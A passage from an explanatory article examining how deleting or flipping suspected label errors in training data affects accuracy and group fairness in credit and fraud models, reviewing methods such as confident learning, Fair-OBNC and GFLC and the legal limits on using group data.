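Suppose three borrowers have the same unusual features, all three defaulted, and 30% of labels are wrong in each direction. A model flexible enough to memorise its training data will give such borrowers a default risk equal to the share of the three labelled "defaulted". Loss correction subtracts the 30% noise rate from this share and divides the result by 0.4, which is 1 minus the two noise rates.

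- If two of the three labels are right, the model without correction learns a risk of 67%, and correction raises it to 92%, closer to the truth.
- If only one label is right, the model learns a risk of 33%, and correction lowers it to 8%, further from the truth.

Correction therefore helps when most of the labels for a kind of case are right and does harm when most are wrong. Liu proves that the probability that it helps is at least 1 − exp(−2*l*(½ − ρ)²), where *l* is the number of matching cases and ρ is the noise rate for their true outcome. As *l* grows, this probability approaches 1, and at a noise rate of 30% the exact chance that most of the labels are wrong falls quickly.

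| Borrowers with the same features | Chance that most of their labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| 3 | 22% |
| 11 | 8% |
| 51 | 0.1% |

The problem would hardly show in overall accuracy. Liu shows that memorising wrong labels lowers total accuracy more when a case is common, so a method can raise average accuracy while making predictions worse for rare cases. If the rare cases come mostly from a disadvantaged group, that group gets the worse predictions.

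Liu's theorems don't cover deletion, but the paper suggests that deletion probably has the same weakness. If two of the three defaulters in the example are recorded as repayers, the third's correct label looks like an error, and a filter may delete that record. Liu recommends collecting several labels for rare cases instead of dropping them. A bank can observe only one outcome per loan, but it could check the files of unusual borrowers by hand.

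The theory fits loans imperfectly because it assumes that people with the same features have the same true outcome. In real loan data, one of three borrowers with identical features may default while the other two repay, and all three labels may be correct. Being a rare case also differs from belonging to a small group, since a table with thousands of women may still have very few self-employed women over 70.

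Chibane and colleagues warn that filtering might remove a minority class or group from a dataset entirely. In their small artificial example, deleting the ten most suspicious records before calibration would have left a model with nothing to learn the rare class from.

Fraud data could have the same problem. In Variant II of the Bank Account Fraud data, 100,000 applications from the younger group would include about 400 frauds. A bank that deleted the most suspicious 1% of those applications would remove 1,000 records, which could include every fraud. If they did, only the group's honest applicants would remain in the data, and a model retrained on it would have no basis for flagging anyone in the group. This would benefit young honest applicants and young fraudsters at the bank's expense.

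A whole group would disappear only if the software flagged both the group's common and rare outcomes as suspect. Chibane and colleagues didn't test this, but they found that calibrating the detector led to significantly better models after filtering. However, they chose how much to delete, from 10% to 90% of the records, by testing each option on correct labels, which a bank seldom has.

### A separate model for each group

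Some researchers have designed filters to make models fairer. One is a three-step method from Zhang and colleagues, who argue that ordinary confident learning can mistake correct labels in a disadvantaged group for errors, because the training data includes too few similar people for the model to make confident predictions about them.

1. Train one small neural network on each group.
2. Have both networks assess every record in the table, including those of the other group.
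3. Train a third network on the records that neither of the first two flagged.

A network trained only on men hasn't learned the errors in women's labels, so it may flag errors that a network trained on women would miss. But it may also flag correct labels if the features really predict outcomes differently for men and women.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the threshold that a predicted probability must reach. Confident learning uses the class's average predicted probability, which a few very confident predictions can raise. The new version reduces the influence of those predictions and subtracts a margin for uncertainty, which makes it more likely to keep correct labels that have less confident predictions. On artificial data with 40% noise, it cut the test error from 3.6% to 0.9%.

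The main tests used Adult, COMPAS, a table of 30,000 credit card customers and a table of law students. The positive class was the desirable outcome. In one test, Zhang and colleagues changed 40% of the privileged group's negatives to positives and 40% of the disadvantaged group's positives to negatives. In another, they changed only the disadvantaged group's labels. The arrows show the change from ordinary confident learning to the new filter, and the gap is the difference in true positive rates between the groups.

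| | Error, both groups' labels changed | Gap | Error, one group's labels changed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 25.1% → 16.8% | 24 → 15 points | 21.5% → 17.5% | 16 → 9 points |
| COMPAS | 49.8% → 31.9% | 19 → 17 | 32.1% → 30.1% | 19 → 16 |
| Law students | 16.0% → 9.3% | 26 → 9 | 22.3% → 9.2% | 31 → 8 |
| Credit cards | 20.5% → 19.3% | 3 → 2 | 20.3% → 18.9% | 2 → 1 |

The new filter was more accurate and fairer than ordinary confident learning in every row. The improvement was large on the income and law student data but small on the credit card data, where there was little unfairness to remove.

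But ordinary confident learning did so badly that beating it proves little. Its error rate on Adult was 25.1%, while predicting a low income for everyone would give an error rate of about 24%. On COMPAS, with both groups' labels changed, it did about as well as tossing a coin, though its results varied widely between runs.

The high error rate may explain this. Suppose 60% of a group of women truly have high incomes, but 40% of those high earners are mislabeled as low earners. Only 36% of the group will then be labeled high earners. Those labels are all correct, but they are in the minority, so the filter is likely to delete them and keep the wrong ones.

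Zhang and colleagues don't report results for a model trained on the unfiltered records, so their tables show that one filter is better than another, but not that either is better than no filtering.

One method in the tables keeps every record but changes how much each one counts. When only the disadvantaged group's labels were changed, at a rate of 40%, this method left a gap of 1 point among law students, compared with 8 for the new filter, with almost the same error (9.4% against 9.2%). On COMPAS its gap was also smaller, at 4 points against 16, but it was wrong about 41% of the defendants. The paper's claim that its filter is consistently the fairest is therefore too strong.

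The COMPAS results have another weakness, because the table had 7,214 people, the size of ProPublica's uncorrected version.

### Selecting records during training

*Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with the same lead author, does compare its method with random selection. The method chooses records throughout training instead of deleting them beforehand. At each step, it draws 320 images, scores each one, and trains on the 32 that score highest.

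The score compares the model in training with CLIP, a general image model already trained on a very large collection of pictures and text. An image is worth selecting if the model in training hasn't yet learned it but its label is plausible according to CLIP. Images with wrong labels should fail the second condition. Another term in the score is meant to offset any bias in CLIP, and the method then resamples the chosen images to balance the groups.

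The researchers tested the method on two sets of face photographs. In CelebA, the task was to predict heavy makeup, and the groups were men and women. In LFW+a, the task was to predict gender, and the groups were people with and without wavy hair. Each arrow in this table points from the result with random selection to the result with the new method.

| Photographs and noise rate | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
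|---|---|---|
| LFW+a, 20% | 89.0% → 90.9% | 3 → 1 points |
| LFW+a, 40% | 79.8% → 88.7% | 7 → 4 |
| CelebA, 20% | 82.0% → 86.5% | 29 → 21 |
| CelebA, 40% | 81.0% → 85.2% | 31 → 20 |

Selection improved both accuracy and fairness, which is good evidence that leaving out suspect records can help. It worked even though CLIP alone was only about 62% accurate on CelebA. But a 35-point difference in true positive rates remained on CelebA at 40% noise.

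The method would be hard to use for loans. A general image model can often detect makeup in a photograph, but no model can determine from a loan application whether the applicant repaid. The theory also assumes an ideal dataset in which labels don't depend on group. Heavy makeup is far more common among women, so a smaller demographic parity gap doesn't necessarily mean better predictions. If two groups of borrowers really default at different rates, part of that difference would count as an error to remove under the same assumption.

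The paper's final formula also seems to have a sign reversed. As printed, it gives higher scores to labels that are less plausible according to CLIP, the opposite of the stated aim. This may be only a misprint, but anyone who copied the formula could select the wrong labels.

### Removing records that widen a gap

Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, choose records by their effect on fairness, whether or not their labels look wrong. Their method uses influence functions to estimate how much replacing or deleting each record would reduce the gap between groups. The estimated reduction is

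−gᵀH⁻¹(r − r′).

Here r describes how the record's error changes as the model's parameters change, and r′ describes the same for its replacement. If the bank deletes the record, r′ is zero. H describes how sharply the total training error curves, which determines how far the parameters will move, and g gives the effect of that movement on the gap. A large positive result means replacing or deleting the record should make the model fairer.

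A replacement record can have a different label or different features, or belong to a different group. To change the group, Yao and Liu trained a generative model to turn, say, a woman's loan application into a similar one from a man. The original model then predicted the label for this invented applicant.

The method was tested on COMPAS, Adult, CelebA and an artificial table of 1,000 rows. The records with the highest influence were replaced and the model was trained again, with the training repeated ten times. Gaps in demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all narrowed. On COMPAS, at an accuracy of about 60%, the model was sometimes fairer than one trained with a fairness constraint. The estimated changes in the demographic parity gap roughly matched the actual changes.

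Deletion was less reliable than replacement. Yao and Liu made the artificial table small to show that removing training records can make a model worse. A bank with few borrowers from some group would face the same risk even if its table were large.

Deletion worked better against records that someone had planted. Yao and Liu tested this by giving some people in Adult a false label, with a probability that depended on their group and outcome, and changing their recorded race to white. The method found these records with high precision, and removing them made the model fairer. But planted records like these share a consistent pattern, which a clerk's mistakes may lack.

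A more basic problem is that a record can widen a gap and still be correct. Suppose that 40 of 100 borrowers in group B repaid, compared with 60 of 100 in group A. Deleting 33 of B's 60 defaulters would raise its recorded repayment rate to about 60% and might produce a model that approves both groups equally often, but it would do so by hiding real defaults. More creditworthy applicants in B would get loans, but so would more applicants likely to default, and the bank would underestimate its losses. If prejudice or poor record-keeping had created those 33 defaults, the same deletions would make the data more accurate. The influence score can't be used to tell these two situations apart.

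### When deletion helps

Deletion is the right remedy for rows that don't belong in the table, such as the 998 correctly labelled defendants whom Barenstein removed from ProPublica's table and the planted records in Adult.

Deleting records of real borrowers with suspect labels is most likely to help when most of the flagged labels are wrong, the two kinds of label error are about equally common within each group, and plenty of similar borrowers remain. It is most likely to do harm when the flagged labels are unexpected but correct, as they probably were at LendingClub, or when a small group loses most of its records of one outcome. The experiments with artificial errors suggest that a filter that accounts for groups does less harm than one that ignores them.

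*Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness* (Deck, Zipperling and colleagues, 2026) reviews 79 papers, 41 of which proposed or tested ways to make models fairer by changing the data. Removing low-quality or bias-inducing records was among the most common approaches, as was giving more weight to useful ones. Most of the studies treated fairness measures as secondary and evaluated them in little depth.

A bank could run a more direct test by training one model on all its records and another on the filtered ones, then comparing them on past cases whose labels staff have checked. The bank should leave these test cases unfiltered. Suppose a group has 200 defaults among the test cases and the model catches 112 of them, or 56%. If a filter deletes 60 defaults because their predicted risk was low, all 60 will probably be ones the model missed. The model then appears to catch 112 of 140 defaults, or 80%,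 although it hasn't changed.

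## What happens when suspected labels are changed instead

A lender can flip a suspect record's label instead of deleting the record, changing "defaulted" to "repaid" or the reverse. Flipping is better than deleting if the original label was wrong, because the borrower stays in the data with the right outcome, but worse if the label was correct, because flipping introduces an error.

Suppose again that groups A and B each have 1,000 borrowers, of whom 200 defaulted, and that every label is correct. The software flags 10 defaults in A and 60 in B. Deleting those records lowers B's default rate from 20% to 14.9%. Flipping their labels instead lowers it to 14% and leaves the bank's data with 70 false repayments, 60 of them in B.

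Flipping suspected labels reduces the number of errors only if more than half of those labels are wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* reports that 51% were wrong on average. At that rate, flipping 100 suspected labels would correct 51 and make 49 correct ones wrong.

### Flipping the labels in five real datasets

Guha and colleagues tested flipping suspected labels on Adult, the Californian census data, the two credit tables and the heart data, without adding artificial errors. They always treated the good outcome as the positive class.

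1. They drew up to 15,000 records from a table and split them into training and test data.
2. They ran Cleanlab on the training data and flipped every label it flagged.
3. They trained one model on the original labels and another on the flipped ones. They used three kinds of model: logistic regression, nearest neighbours and boosted decision trees.
4. They scored both models on the same test records, whose labels they left alone.
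5. They repeated this 100 times for each kind of model, and counted a change only if it was statistically significant.

Accuracy improved in over 60% of cases. The effect on fairness depended on the measure.

| | Groups by one characteristic, such as sex | Groups by two, such as sex and race |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity improved | 81% | 100% |
| Predictive parity improved | 33.3% | 33.3% |
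| Predictive parity worsened | 47.6% | 66.7% |
| Demographic parity worsened | over 75% | over 75% |

The percentages in the first column are based on only 21 comparisons per measure (seven pairings of a dataset with a characteristic, times three kinds of model), so 81% means 17 of 21. Those in the second column are based on only 12.

A single change in a lender's decisions can produce all of these results, even though they may look contradictory. The invented lender has 100 applicants in each group, of whom 60 in A and 40 in B would repay. Suppose flipping some training labels leads its model to approve more people.

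| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in A | 48 repayers, 12 defaulters | 54 repayers, 16 defaulters |
| Approved in B | 24 repayers, 6 defaulters | 32 repayers, 6 defaulters |
| Correct decisions | 77% | 82% |
| True positive rate, A and B | 80%, 60% | 90%, 80% |
| Precision, A and B | 80%, 80% | 77%, 84% |
| Share approved, A and B | 60%, 30% | 70%, 38% |

Accuracy rises, and the gap in true positive rates falls from 20 points to 10. But the gap in precision grows from zero to 7 points, and the gap in approval rates grows from 30 points to 32. Fourteen more repayers get a loan, eight of them in B, but so do four more defaulters, all in A.

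Guha and colleagues interpret their results similarly. They think flipping labels made the models less cautious, so more undeserving people in the privileged group got the good outcome. This is plausible, but their percentages measure how often a gap grew or shrank, so we can't tell from them which group's rate changed.

The rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the flipped labels were wrong either. Because the test labels stayed as recorded, accuracy here means agreement with the record. Suppose a borrower with a 10% risk of default lost her job and defaulted. Her label is correct, but flipping it pushes the model towards predicting that similar borrowers will repay, which is still the best guess. The flip adds an error to the training data but slightly improves the yes-or-no predictions. It also makes the model's risk estimates worse, which accuracy doesn't measure.

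### Why the paper's title is gloomier than its results on labels

Guha and colleagues warn in their paper's title that automated cleaning can hurt fairness, and they add in the abstract that it is more likely to worsen fairness than to improve it. Both statements cover three kinds of cleaning: flipping labels, filling in missing values, and replacing extreme values with typical ones.

Cleaning worsened fairness in 24.8% to 32.1% of 318 comparisons and improved it in 13.5% to 15.7%, depending on the kind of model. Only 21 of the 318 involved labels, and the label experiment accounts for about 3,000 of the study's 26,400 models, half of them trained on uncleaned data. Most of the other comparisons, 189, involved extreme values, where cleaning worsened equal opportunity 48.7% of the time and improved it 3.7% of the time. The overall result therefore mainly reflects extreme values. For labels,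 the results were good by equal opportunity, bad by demographic parity and mixed by predictive parity.

Guha and colleagues did not test deletion, so their results can't show whether a lender should flip a suspect label or drop the record. They also tried only one way to find suspect labels and one way to repair them.

### Six methods of correction

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues (2023) compared six correction methods, none of which takes account of groups. They treated the labels in nine OpenML tables as correct, added errors, applied each method and trained a logistic regression model on the corrected data.

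They added the errors in two ways. In one, they gave members of the protected group a positive label with a set probability. In the other, they also gave everyone else a negative label with the same probability.

| Method | How it changes labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid correction | Two very different models must agree on the new label | Best balance of fairness and performance |
| Clustering | Each record gets the label that prevails among similar records | Smallest gap between groups, but a large loss of performance |
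| Polishing | Each record gets the label that most models predict | Slightly fairer than no correction |
| Self-training | A model trained on trusted records relabels the least plausible of the others | Slightly fairer than no correction |
| Ordering-based | Models vote, and the most lopsided defeats are flipped | Labels closest to the originals, but almost no change in the model |
| Bayesian entropy | Labels change where several models confidently disagree with them | Poor on both counts |

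The hybrid method first sorts the records into clusters and gives each cluster a label. Records count as trustworthy if their label matches their cluster's label, and as doubtful otherwise. The method then trains two models on the trustworthy records. If both models give a doubtful record the same label, the method assigns it that label and moves it to the trustworthy group. The method repeats this until no doubtful records remain or it reaches a set number of rounds.

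The ordering-based method's result is the most surprising, because it contradicts the expectation that the most accurate labels produce the fairest model. The number of correct labels doesn't show where the remaining errors are. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, all in group B. A method that changes nothing leaves 90% of the labels correct. Another method corrects all 100 but corrupts 150 others, spread evenly over both groups and both outcomes. It leaves only 85% correct but removes the bias against B.

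Clustering has the opposite problem. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues point out that two groups can have equal false positive rates because both rates are high, so a model that is equally bad for both groups counts as fair by this measure.

The study also corrected the test labels with the same method as the training labels, as a company without clean test data might. Polishing, self-training and Bayesian entropy then made the model look better at prediction than it was, while the hybrid method gave a roughly correct estimate of how well it predicted.

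The ranking is hard to apply to loans. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues chose the protected group and the positive class arbitrarily, and some of the tables aren't about people, such as one that classifies chemicals by whether they biodegrade. The researchers also used a cut-off of 50% throughout, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for many decisions in which discrimination matters.

### Judging each group by its own standard

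Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2025), in *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning*, look for label errors by running confident learning separately on each group. They use a separate model to predict outcomes in each group and take the thresholds from that group's average predictions. With default as the positive class, the software flags a recorded repayment if its predicted risk is at least the average for the group's recorded defaulters. It flags a recorded default if its predicted risk is at most the average for the group's recorded repayers.

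The method only flags records, so a bank must still decide what to do with them. In an earlier version, *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023), Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky deleted the flagged records. The newer paper suggests sending them to experts, who would change a label only if they had evidence that it was wrong.

Li and colleagues first tested the method on 10,000 artificial records, 30% of them from a minority. They recorded many of the minority's positives as negative and some of the majority's negatives as positive, with a few errors of the other kinds. The table gives the share of wrong labels found by ordinary confident learning and by the group-by-group version.

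| Main error rates, minority and majority | Found in the minority | Found in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 10% | 22% → 82% | 72% → 76% |
| 30%, 10% | 27% → 70% | 67% → 73% |
| 30%, 20% | 34% → 69% | 59% → 70% |

The method greatly improves results for the minority without worsening them for the majority, but the artificial data suit it unusually well. Li and colleagues arranged the features so that the lines separating positives from negatives in the two groups were almost at right angles. A single model for both groups then mostly learns the majority's pattern and fails on the minority. If income and debt predict default in roughly the same way for both groups of borrowers, separate models will help much less.

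The second test by Li and colleagues is more convincing because it used real errors. Each online post in the dataset had two labels, an ordinary one from asking people whether the post was hate speech and a more careful one built from eight separate questions. Li and colleagues looked for posts where the two labels disagreed, and grouped the posts by the sexuality, race or gender of the people they were about. Their method found more of these errors than competing methods did in every group except posts about men, where it came second.

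They included only groups with at least 3,000 posts, and the ten invented loans from the earlier example show why size matters. If the separate models gave those loans the same probabilities as before, group A would have one recorded default with a predicted risk of 10% and four recorded repayments with an average risk of 10%. The method would flag the default and three of the four repayments, although all five labels are correct, because one unusual borrower would set the standard for the whole group.

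Separate thresholds for each group don't protect the correct labels of unlucky borrowers either. When a borrower who looked safe defaults and the default is correctly recorded, it is still unexpected for her group, however large the group is. Experts with access to the bank's files would see that she really did default, whereas automatic flipping would relabel her as having repaid.

### Flipping labels until the groups match

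Some methods use group membership to decide which labels to change. The best documented is Fair-OBNC, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues developed in 2024 from the ordering-based method. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 borrowers in group A and 400 of 1,000 in group B repaid, and that repayment is the positive class.

1. Train several models, say ten, on different samples of the data. The user can hide the group column from them.
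2. Have the models vote on every record, and calculate its margin, (2*v*ᵧ − *v*)/*v*. Here *v* is the number of models and *v*ᵧ is the number that vote for the recorded label. If only one of the ten does, the margin is −0.8.
3. List the records whose labels lost the vote, starting with the heaviest defeats.
4. Calculate how many labels each group must change. Overall, 50% of the borrowers repaid. If the user allows a tolerance of 5%, each group's rate must be between 47.5% and 52.5%. Group A therefore has 75 repayments too many, and B has 75 too few.
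5. Go down the list and flip a label only if this moves its group towards the permitted range. Stop when both groups are inside it, when the number of flips reaches a limit, or when the remaining votes are too close.

The method uses the vote to choose which labels to change, but the target limits how many can change and in which direction. For example, if a clerk recorded a repayer in group A as a defaulter, the method won't correct the label, even if all ten models vote against it, because A already has too many repayments to meet the target.

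Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested the method on Variant II of the Bank Account Fraud data, in which fraud is the positive class. They first made fraud equally common in the older and younger groups, then flipped labels only in the older group. The results below are averages over 50 random settings of the method, with 10% of each kind of label flipped.

| | Before correction | After correction |
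|---|---|---|
| Older honest applicants recorded as fraud | 10% | 5.7% |
| Older frauds recorded as honest | 10% | 30.7% |
| Younger honest applicants recorded as fraud | 0% | 2.0% |
| Younger frauds recorded as honest | 0% | 0% |
| All labels that are correct | about 95% | 96.0% |

The method removed nearly half of the false fraud labels from older people. It also wrongly labelled 2% of younger people as fraudulent, though all of their labels had been correct. If about 1.15% of applications are fraudulent, more than 60% of the younger group's fraud labels are now false.

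This happens because the method moves both groups toward the overall fraud rate of about 6%. The errors had raised the recorded rate among older applicants to about 11%, while the rate among younger applicants stayed near 1%. The method therefore lowers the older group's rate and raises the younger group's until the two are equal. It cannot detect that the younger group's rate was already correct.

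At noise rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, the corrected tables were 97.9%, 96.0% and 92.3% accurate, compared with about 97.5%, 95% and 90% if the errors had been left alone. The original ordering-based method did far worse than no correction. It flipped about 27% of the labels on average, leaving only 75% to 81% correct. Presumably, the averages were poor partly because some of the random settings were bad.

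Fair-OBNC did almost nothing about missed fraud. When the researchers relabelled 10% of the older group's frauds as honest, 9.9% of the group's frauds were still mislabelled after correction. The errors had lowered the recorded fraud rate only from about 1.15% to 1.04%, so there was hardly any gap to close. This is a serious weakness because Tittelfitz, in his work at Amazon, considers undetected fraud the more common error.

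Models trained on data corrected by Fair-OBNC did better on the measure the method is designed to improve. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had each model flag the riskiest 1% of applicants, then divided the lower of the two groups' flag rates by the higher. Compared with training on the noisy labels, Fair-OBNC raised this ratio by 150% on average, but the models caught slightly less fraud. A much simpler method, which resamples the records until fraud is equally common in both groups, did about as well without changing any labels.

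An older relabelling method called massaging, which uses a single model to choose which labels to flip, made the models less fair. With any amount of noise, the models trained on its output flagged only people from one group, because the relabelled applicants all received very high scores and filled the top 1%.

### A version that looks at neighbours

Sulaiman and Roy kept Fair-OBNC's formula for the number of flips but changed how the method chooses the records. Their method, GFLC, links each applicant to the ten most similar ones and gives every record a score:

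0.2(1 − M) + 0.6L + 0.2ΔDP.

M is high when a model is confident about the record, so the first term favours borderline cases. L is high when similar applicants have the other label, and closer neighbours count for more. Before calculating L, the method strengthens links inside tightly connected clusters and weakens links between them. ΔDP is how much flipping the label would improve demographic parity.

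The first term is a strange choice because it gives priority to records the model is unsure about, whereas most detectors start with records for which a model confidently predicts a different label. The last term probably has little effect, because in a table with hundreds of thousands of people in each group, flipping one label changes the parity ratio by less than one part in 10,000. If so, nearly all of the method's tendency to equalise the groups comes from the number of flips, which Sulaiman and Roy took from Fair-OBNC.

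They compared the two methods on the same fraud data. The table gives the AUC on clean test labels.

| Noise rate in the older group | Fair-OBNC | GFLC |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.813 | 0.874 |
| 10% | 0.783 | 0.843 |
| 20% | 0.752 | 0.799 |

At every cut-off, the models trained with GFLC also flagged both age groups at nearly the same rate. With Fair-OBNC, the groups' rates diverged as the cut-off rose until, at 5% noise, one was about a twentieth of the other.

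However, this comparison favours GFLC because Sulaiman and Roy used one fixed configuration of their own method but averaged Fair-OBNC over 50 random ones. They also don't report results for a model trained on the uncorrected labels, so the table can't show whether either method is better than doing nothing.

### Is every difference between groups an error?

The main objection to these methods is that they treat any large difference between groups as a mistake in the labels. Suppose the 600 repayments recorded in group A and the 400 in B are all correct. Fair-OBNC would still try to relabel 75 of A's repayers as defaulters and 75 of B's defaulters as repayers.

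If the method chose those people at random, a bank that refuses anyone whose learned risk is above 50% would begin refusing at a true risk of 43% in A and 57% in B. An applicant with a 50% risk would get a loan in B but not in A. Creditworthy people in A would be refused loans, and some people in B would borrow money they couldn't repay. The method instead picks people whose outcomes differed from the models' predictions, so the harm would be distributed differently, but it would still add 150 false labels.

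The same calculation gives odd results on real tables such as Adult, where about 24% of all people but only 11% of women have incomes above $50,000. To bring women within 5% of the overall rate, the method would have to relabel almost 12 of every 100 women as high earners. More than half of the women labeled as high earners would then have incomes of $50,000 or less. The income gap may well be unjust, but it isn't a survey error, and a model trained on the new labels would be wrong about how much women earned.

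In ProPublica's uncorrected table, police had rearrested 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants. With the same tolerance and only these two groups, the method would erase 92 real rearrests of black defendants and invent 121 rearrests of white defendants. The table would become a less accurate record of arrests. It might become a more accurate record of offences if police had missed more reoffending by white defendants, but the method would choose the 121 by a vote among models trained on arrests, and that vote cannot identify who committed a crime without being caught.

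A method that aims for equal rates can do harm even when one group's labels are biased. Suppose 500 people in B repaid and the bank wrongly recorded 100 of them as defaulters, while A's 600 repayments are recorded correctly. The right correction is 100 flips in B and none in A. Fair-OBNC would make at most 75 flips in B and up to 75 in A, and all the flips in A would be wrong.

The fraud experiments couldn't reveal this problem because both teams made fraud equally common in the two age groups before adding errors. Every large difference the methods found was therefore due to those errors. In the original Variant II, fraud is almost five times as common in the older group.

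Li and colleagues object to massaging, which also aims for equal rates, because groups can really differ. They point out that some diseases are more common in certain populations, and that hate speech may target some groups more than others. Their own method sets no target for a group's base rate, so it can preserve a real difference. Guha and colleagues likewise say the assumption behind demographic parity is not always realistic.

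*Fair-OBNC* doesn't answer the objection directly, but its settings partly address it. A lender can widen the tolerance, limit the total number of flips or require a more decisive vote. With a 20% tolerance, the permitted range in the loan example would be 40% to 60%, and the method would flip nothing. But to choose the right tolerance, the lender would have to know how much of the gap was real, and it doesn't.

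Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also suggest adapting the method to other definitions of fairness, or using it to repair only one group's labels or only one kind of label. Repairing only one kind of label would suit companies that record blocked applications as fraud, because software could change "fraud" to "honest" for people the company had blocked and leave confirmed frauds alone.

This example suggests a better defence of equal rates. Some labels record a decision, such as whether an employer hired someone. If the employer was prejudiced, that prejudice may have caused most of the gap in hiring rates, and closing the gap may bring the labels nearer to what a fair employer would have decided. Other labels record an event, such as whether a borrower repaid. Discrimination may have contributed to missed payments, for instance by keeping the borrower's wages low, but the borrower still missed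 them. Treating past discrimination as label noise, as Oliveira e Silva and colleagues do, therefore makes more sense for labels that record decisions than for those that record events.

### What lenders may do with data about groups

All these methods require data on group membership. Fair-OBNC can exclude the group column from its voting models, but it still needs the column to calculate the number of flips.

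Rules under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally forbid lenders from asking applicants for consumer credit about their race, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgages are the main exception, because the government requires lenders to collect race, ethnicity and sex to monitor discrimination. A credit card company usually doesn't have this data, although it can estimate race from surnames and addresses.

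Even when a lender has data on race and sex, the same rules forbid it to consider them when it evaluates an applicant. A lender that flipped training labels because of the borrowers' race would be building race into its credit score, which is legally risky even if the final model didn't use race as an input. Using race to choose which files to check, and then correcting only the labels that the files contradict, would probably be easier to defend. Lenders do know their customers' ages, and a statistically sound credit score may use age as long as age doesn't count against applicants who are 62 or over.

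The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as special category data, which companies may not process without a specific exemption. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, so a lender needs only a normal legal basis to process them, but EU law bans sex discrimination in access to services.

The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems process special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, an exemption that fits label cleaning quite well. The Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, but not fraud detection. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exemption to other systems. A developer that relies on the exemption must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also restrict access to the sensitive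 data, not share them with other companies, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.
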